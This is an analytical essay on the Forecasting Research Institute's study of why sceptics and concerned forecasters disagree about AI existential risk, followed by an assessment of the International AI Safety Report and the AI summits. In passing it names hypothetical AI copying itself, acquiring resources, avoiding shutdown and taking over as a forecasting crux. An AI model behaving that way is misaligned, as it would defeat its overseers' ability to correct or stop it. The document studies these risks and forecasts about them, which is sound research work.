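The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how people make predictions, recorded such estimates in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

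Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, and the other two were experts. In an earlier tournament, all 11 had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1 per cent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

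Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics began with essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive for humanity. Participants debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind.

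The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in depth. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked cruxes by how much they would change beliefs on average, so a dramatic event that almost nobody expected ranked low.

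In one of their examples, a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of an event that would lower that estimate to 6.2 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate must rise to 29.7 per cent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Someone who would lower their estimate after good news therefore has to raise it a little if the news doesn't come.

| Estimated risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
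|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a development outside the forum. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people would survive, and one gave no reason. At most three of the 22 participants, therefore, were concerned members who lowered their estimates because of the debate itself.

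The sceptics' results are harder to interpret because their median rose slightly while their mean fell. Five raised their estimates on reflection, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. These changes do not suggest that the group was adopting the other side's view.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two groups understood each other, since both could summarise the opposing arguments well. The groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic saw a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant an 88 per cent chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100.

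The concerned participants and the sceptics remained divided over how soon AI would far exceed people in everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. One of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers could narrow the disagreement, was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of concerned and sceptical participants, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

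These disputes reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after humans spread across the continents. People could apply these views about evidence and history to any subject, so the views are closer to deep-core beliefs than to forecasts. Both groups also said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. If they are right, persuading a few respected insiders may do more to change a group's views than presenting the whole group with better arguments.

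The forum only partly met the framework's conditions for learning. It followed professional norms, had both sides present and kept conflict moderate, though moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative. But its central question was far from tractable, since nobody has data on human extinction by AI. Little learning occurred, as the framework would predict, but this is weak support because almost any failure to learn can be blamed on a missing condition. A harder test would use the same design on a question that experiments can answer, such as how much an open model helps a novice who is trying to make a biological weapon. If opponents still didn't converge, it would be harder to attribute the failure to a missing condition.

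The project is also an imperfect guide to coalitions. It recruited forecasters and researchers who were willing to cooperate, and who had no bill at stake and no members to answer to. It did not set out to include AI ethics advocates. The participants gave their estimates in the weeks after GPT-4 appeared and might answer differently now.

Yet people with very different forecasts did not always disagree about policy. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that most of humanity would die. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, against 40 per cent for the concerned group. People with such views could join the same coalition without settling their dispute over forecasts for 2100,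 if they agreed on who should act and how urgently.

### The International AI Safety Report and the summits

Governments have set up a larger forum of their own, the International AI Safety Report. They agreed to support this scientific review of advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the available safeguards, but makes no policy recommendations.

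The report meets the framework's conditions of prestige and professional norms. Because it recommends no policies, experts can take part without endorsing a halt or a licensing scheme, which keeps conflict moderate. Some of its questions are also tractable, such as how models perform on tests of hacking or biology. But governments nominated the advisers, who don't necessarily speak for accelerationists, unions or civil rights groups in their countries. Critics may also doubt the chair's neutrality because he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, even if he runs the review fairly.

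Agreement on the text is weak evidence of learning, because contributors can settle a disputed sentence by adding "some experts believe" without changing their minds. No published before-and-after estimates show whether any of them did. The organisers could ask contributors for private forecasts at the start and end of each edition. Outside researchers could check whether opposing lobbyists begin to cite the same findings, and whether they still do when a finding hurts their case.

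The summits look less like a forum for learning. At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Officials had changed the event's title from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit", and the 2026 meeting in New Delhi became the "AI Impact Summit".

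Both countries that refused to sign in Paris had changed governments since Bletchley, so people with different beliefs were making the decision. The refusals are therefore not good evidence that governments had learned to worry less about catastrophe. The two governments also gave different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement said too little about national security and global governance. Coding only the missing signatures would miss this difference and put the two governments on the same side.

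Diplomats negotiate summit declarations in advance, and a country may sign to please the host, so its signature may not show that its officials learned anything. Researchers who study learning would do better to follow the officials and scientists who attended several summits under the same government. They could compare what those people told their ministries before the Bletchley summit with what they told them after the New Delhi summit.
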